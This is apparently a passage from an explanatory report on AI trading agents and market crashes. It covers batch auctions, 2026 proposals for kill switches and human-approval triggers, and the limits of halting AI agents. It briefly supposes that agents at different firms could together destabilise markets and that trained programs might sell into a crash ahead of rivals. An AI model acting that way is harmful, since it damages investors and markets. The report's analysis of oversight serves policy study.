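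Suppose a market maker offers shares at $10.01, and a jump in index futures shows that the shares are now worth $10.10. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while nine other fast traders try to buy. If all ten are equally fast, the market maker wins the race one time in ten. The other nine times it loses 9 cents a share, so its average loss per race is about 8 cents a share. To cover such losses, it has to offer worse prices or smaller amounts all day.

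In a batch auction, the market maker usually has time to withdraw the offer before the interval ends. If it doesn't, the nine traders have to outbid one another, which pushes the price close to $10.10 and leaves no bargain for the fastest trader to take. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, a trader one millisecond faster than its rivals gains an advantage only if the news arrives in the last millisecond, about 1% of the time.

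Faster technology has not ended these races. Budish and colleagues found that the typical gap between the prices of E-minis and SPY lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but was about as profitable in both years. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) studied 43 days of messages at the London Stock Exchange and found about one race a minute in each large company's shares. They estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

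These studies measure how much races cost investors, not how often races cause crashes. Batches should make market makers more willing to keep bids in place, but they wouldn't stop market makers from withdrawing because they have reached their inventory limits or fear that a seller knows something they don't. Batches also leave people too little time to intervene, because a loop that ran one round per batch could still finish within seconds.

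Exchanges have been slow to adopt frequent batch auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange ran them every few seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. An exchange that adopts them alone may lose business, since many traders want their orders filled immediately.

### The proposals of 2026

In a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, in June 2026, Breeden said simulations could explore whether market-wide guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" are needed to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She suggested this as a question for research and did not propose a rule, trigger or operator. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* made the idea sound more advanced than it was.

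She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. For example, a firm might train its program with a smaller reward for selling into a crash. In the earlier example, a fall grows without limit when twelve programs each feed back 0.09 of it. If such training cut each response by a quarter, the total feedback would be 0.81, and a 1% fall would stop at about 5.3%. However, a firm that left out the penalty might sell sooner than its rivals and lose less, so regulators would have to check how the trained programs behaved.

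The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft set of 12 practices the same month. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (FSB, 2026) covers topics including management oversight, testing, human supervision and reliance on outside suppliers. It describes the practices as a menu for individual institutions to choose from and does not set an international standard. The FSB (2026) said in its announcement that it had not developed the practices to address recent risks from the most advanced AI models.

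In the final version, in October, the FSB asked more of firms that use agents. They should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also warned that agents' actions and capabilities can change when the agents get new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A firm therefore can't rely indefinitely on limits it set after a single test.

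Human approval suits some trading programs better than others. A program about to sell billions of dollars of futures without a price limit can usually wait for a manager. But a market maker's program that needed approval after every 2% move would stop bidding while it waited, which could worsen a crash. Several 2% moves can happen within a minute, as when sterling fell almost 9% in 38 seconds in 2016. Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee everything that agents do.

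In spring 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). In November, it considered the effects of agents on the whole market. The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) says that agents still seem to have a limited role in functions critical to the financial system. But the committee warned that agents at different firms could together destabilise markets even if each did what its owner intended.

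The committee concluded that firms' internal controls would need to evolve, and that authorities would need to assess whether system-level safeguards were adequate. It did not call for a new circuit breaker or kill switch. An authority that wanted to build one for AI would face at least three practical problems.

### Finding the AI trading agents' orders

An order doesn't show whether the program that placed it learns, and neither does the algorithm identifier that European Union rules require. An authority could require an extra label for programs that learn, backed by a register linking each program to the model it uses. But firms would supply the labels themselves, and they would have a reason to avoid one that could get them cut off in a crisis.

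It is also unclear which programs the label should cover. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These figures include uses other than trading. A kill switch for broadly autonomous agents would miss most of the programs that can act. One for anything that uses AI would cover far more programs, including some used in algorithmic and high-frequency trading, which the Financial Stability Board lists among the current uses of AI in capital markets.

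The Financial Policy Committee wants consumers' AI agents to be traceable, so that authorities can tell which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. The same information about trading agents would help, especially if it included the model and version. But investigators took almost five months to explain the 2010 crash, even with the accounts identified. A kill switch that had to work within seconds would need an automatic trigger, such as an account's rate of selling during a fall, which would work whether or not the seller was an AI trading agent.

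A switch that turns off AI trading agents would also leave in place feedback loops that don't need AI. According to the Bank of England, recent trading in South Korean shares shows how exchange-traded funds that invest with borrowed money can amplify price falls. Suppose such a fund has $100 million of capital and follows a fixed rule to hold twice its capital in shares, so it starts with $200 million of them. If prices fall by 5%, its shares are worth $190 million and its capital is $90 million. Its target is now $180 million, so it has to sell $10 million of shares.

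### Losing bids as well as sales

AI trading agents might supply many of a market's bids as well as its sales. The feedback g depends on how much traders sell as the price falls and on how far each sale moves it. Suppose agents account for a share a of the selling and a share b of the bids. If price impact is inversely proportional to the depth of the order book, cutting them off changes the feedback to

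new g = old g × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

If g was 0.9, a 1% fall would have grown to 10% without the switch. The result of using the switch depends on what the agents were doing:

| Agents' share of selling | Agents' share of bids | New g | Total fall from an initial 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.36 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.9 | 10% |
| 50% | 80% | 2.25 | Grows without limit |

A switch that cuts off a whole group of trading agents helps only if those agents supply a larger share of the selling than of the bids. Nobody has measured these shares for AI trading agents. In the Treasury market in 2014, principal trading firms ran both market-making and trend-following programs, so cutting off all of these firms would have stopped both.

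A halt for everyone avoids this problem by stopping sales and bids together. Another option is to block only sell orders that would trade immediately against waiting bids, and let programs keep their own bids in place. The US has a similar rule for short sales. Once a share has fallen 10% in a day, traders can generally sell it short only at a price above the best bid, so short sellers can't use up the bids. A version for AI trading agents would still depend on identifying them. It could also stop a market maker from selling to reduce its risk, which might make the market maker less willing to bid.

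### Markets that stay open

A halt may also shift selling from one market to another. Suppose investors are selling similar assets in two equally deep markets, and their sales would lower the price in each by 2%. If one market halts and all its sellers move to the other, the price there falls by about 4%. Traders in the halted market see that lower price when trading resumes. In practice, some sellers would wait, but arbitrageurs could no longer spread the remaining sales across both markets.

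US shares and index futures halt together so that trading in one doesn't continue while the other is paused. Currency trading is harder to halt because banks and trading platforms in many countries deal in currencies directly. When sterling futures paused in Chicago in 2016, most sterling trading continued, though market makers may have become more cautious. Similarly, a kill switch that covered only firms under British supervision would let other firms keep trading. Cryptocurrency exchanges trade day and night and have no common halt.

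Breeden called for closer cooperation between central banks and regulators in different countries because the effects of new AI capabilities can spread across borders. If regulators agreed on when to stop trading, fewer sales would move to markets that were still open. But a halt across every linked market would leave investors who needed cash with nowhere to sell, so they would have even more reason to rush to sell as the halt approached.
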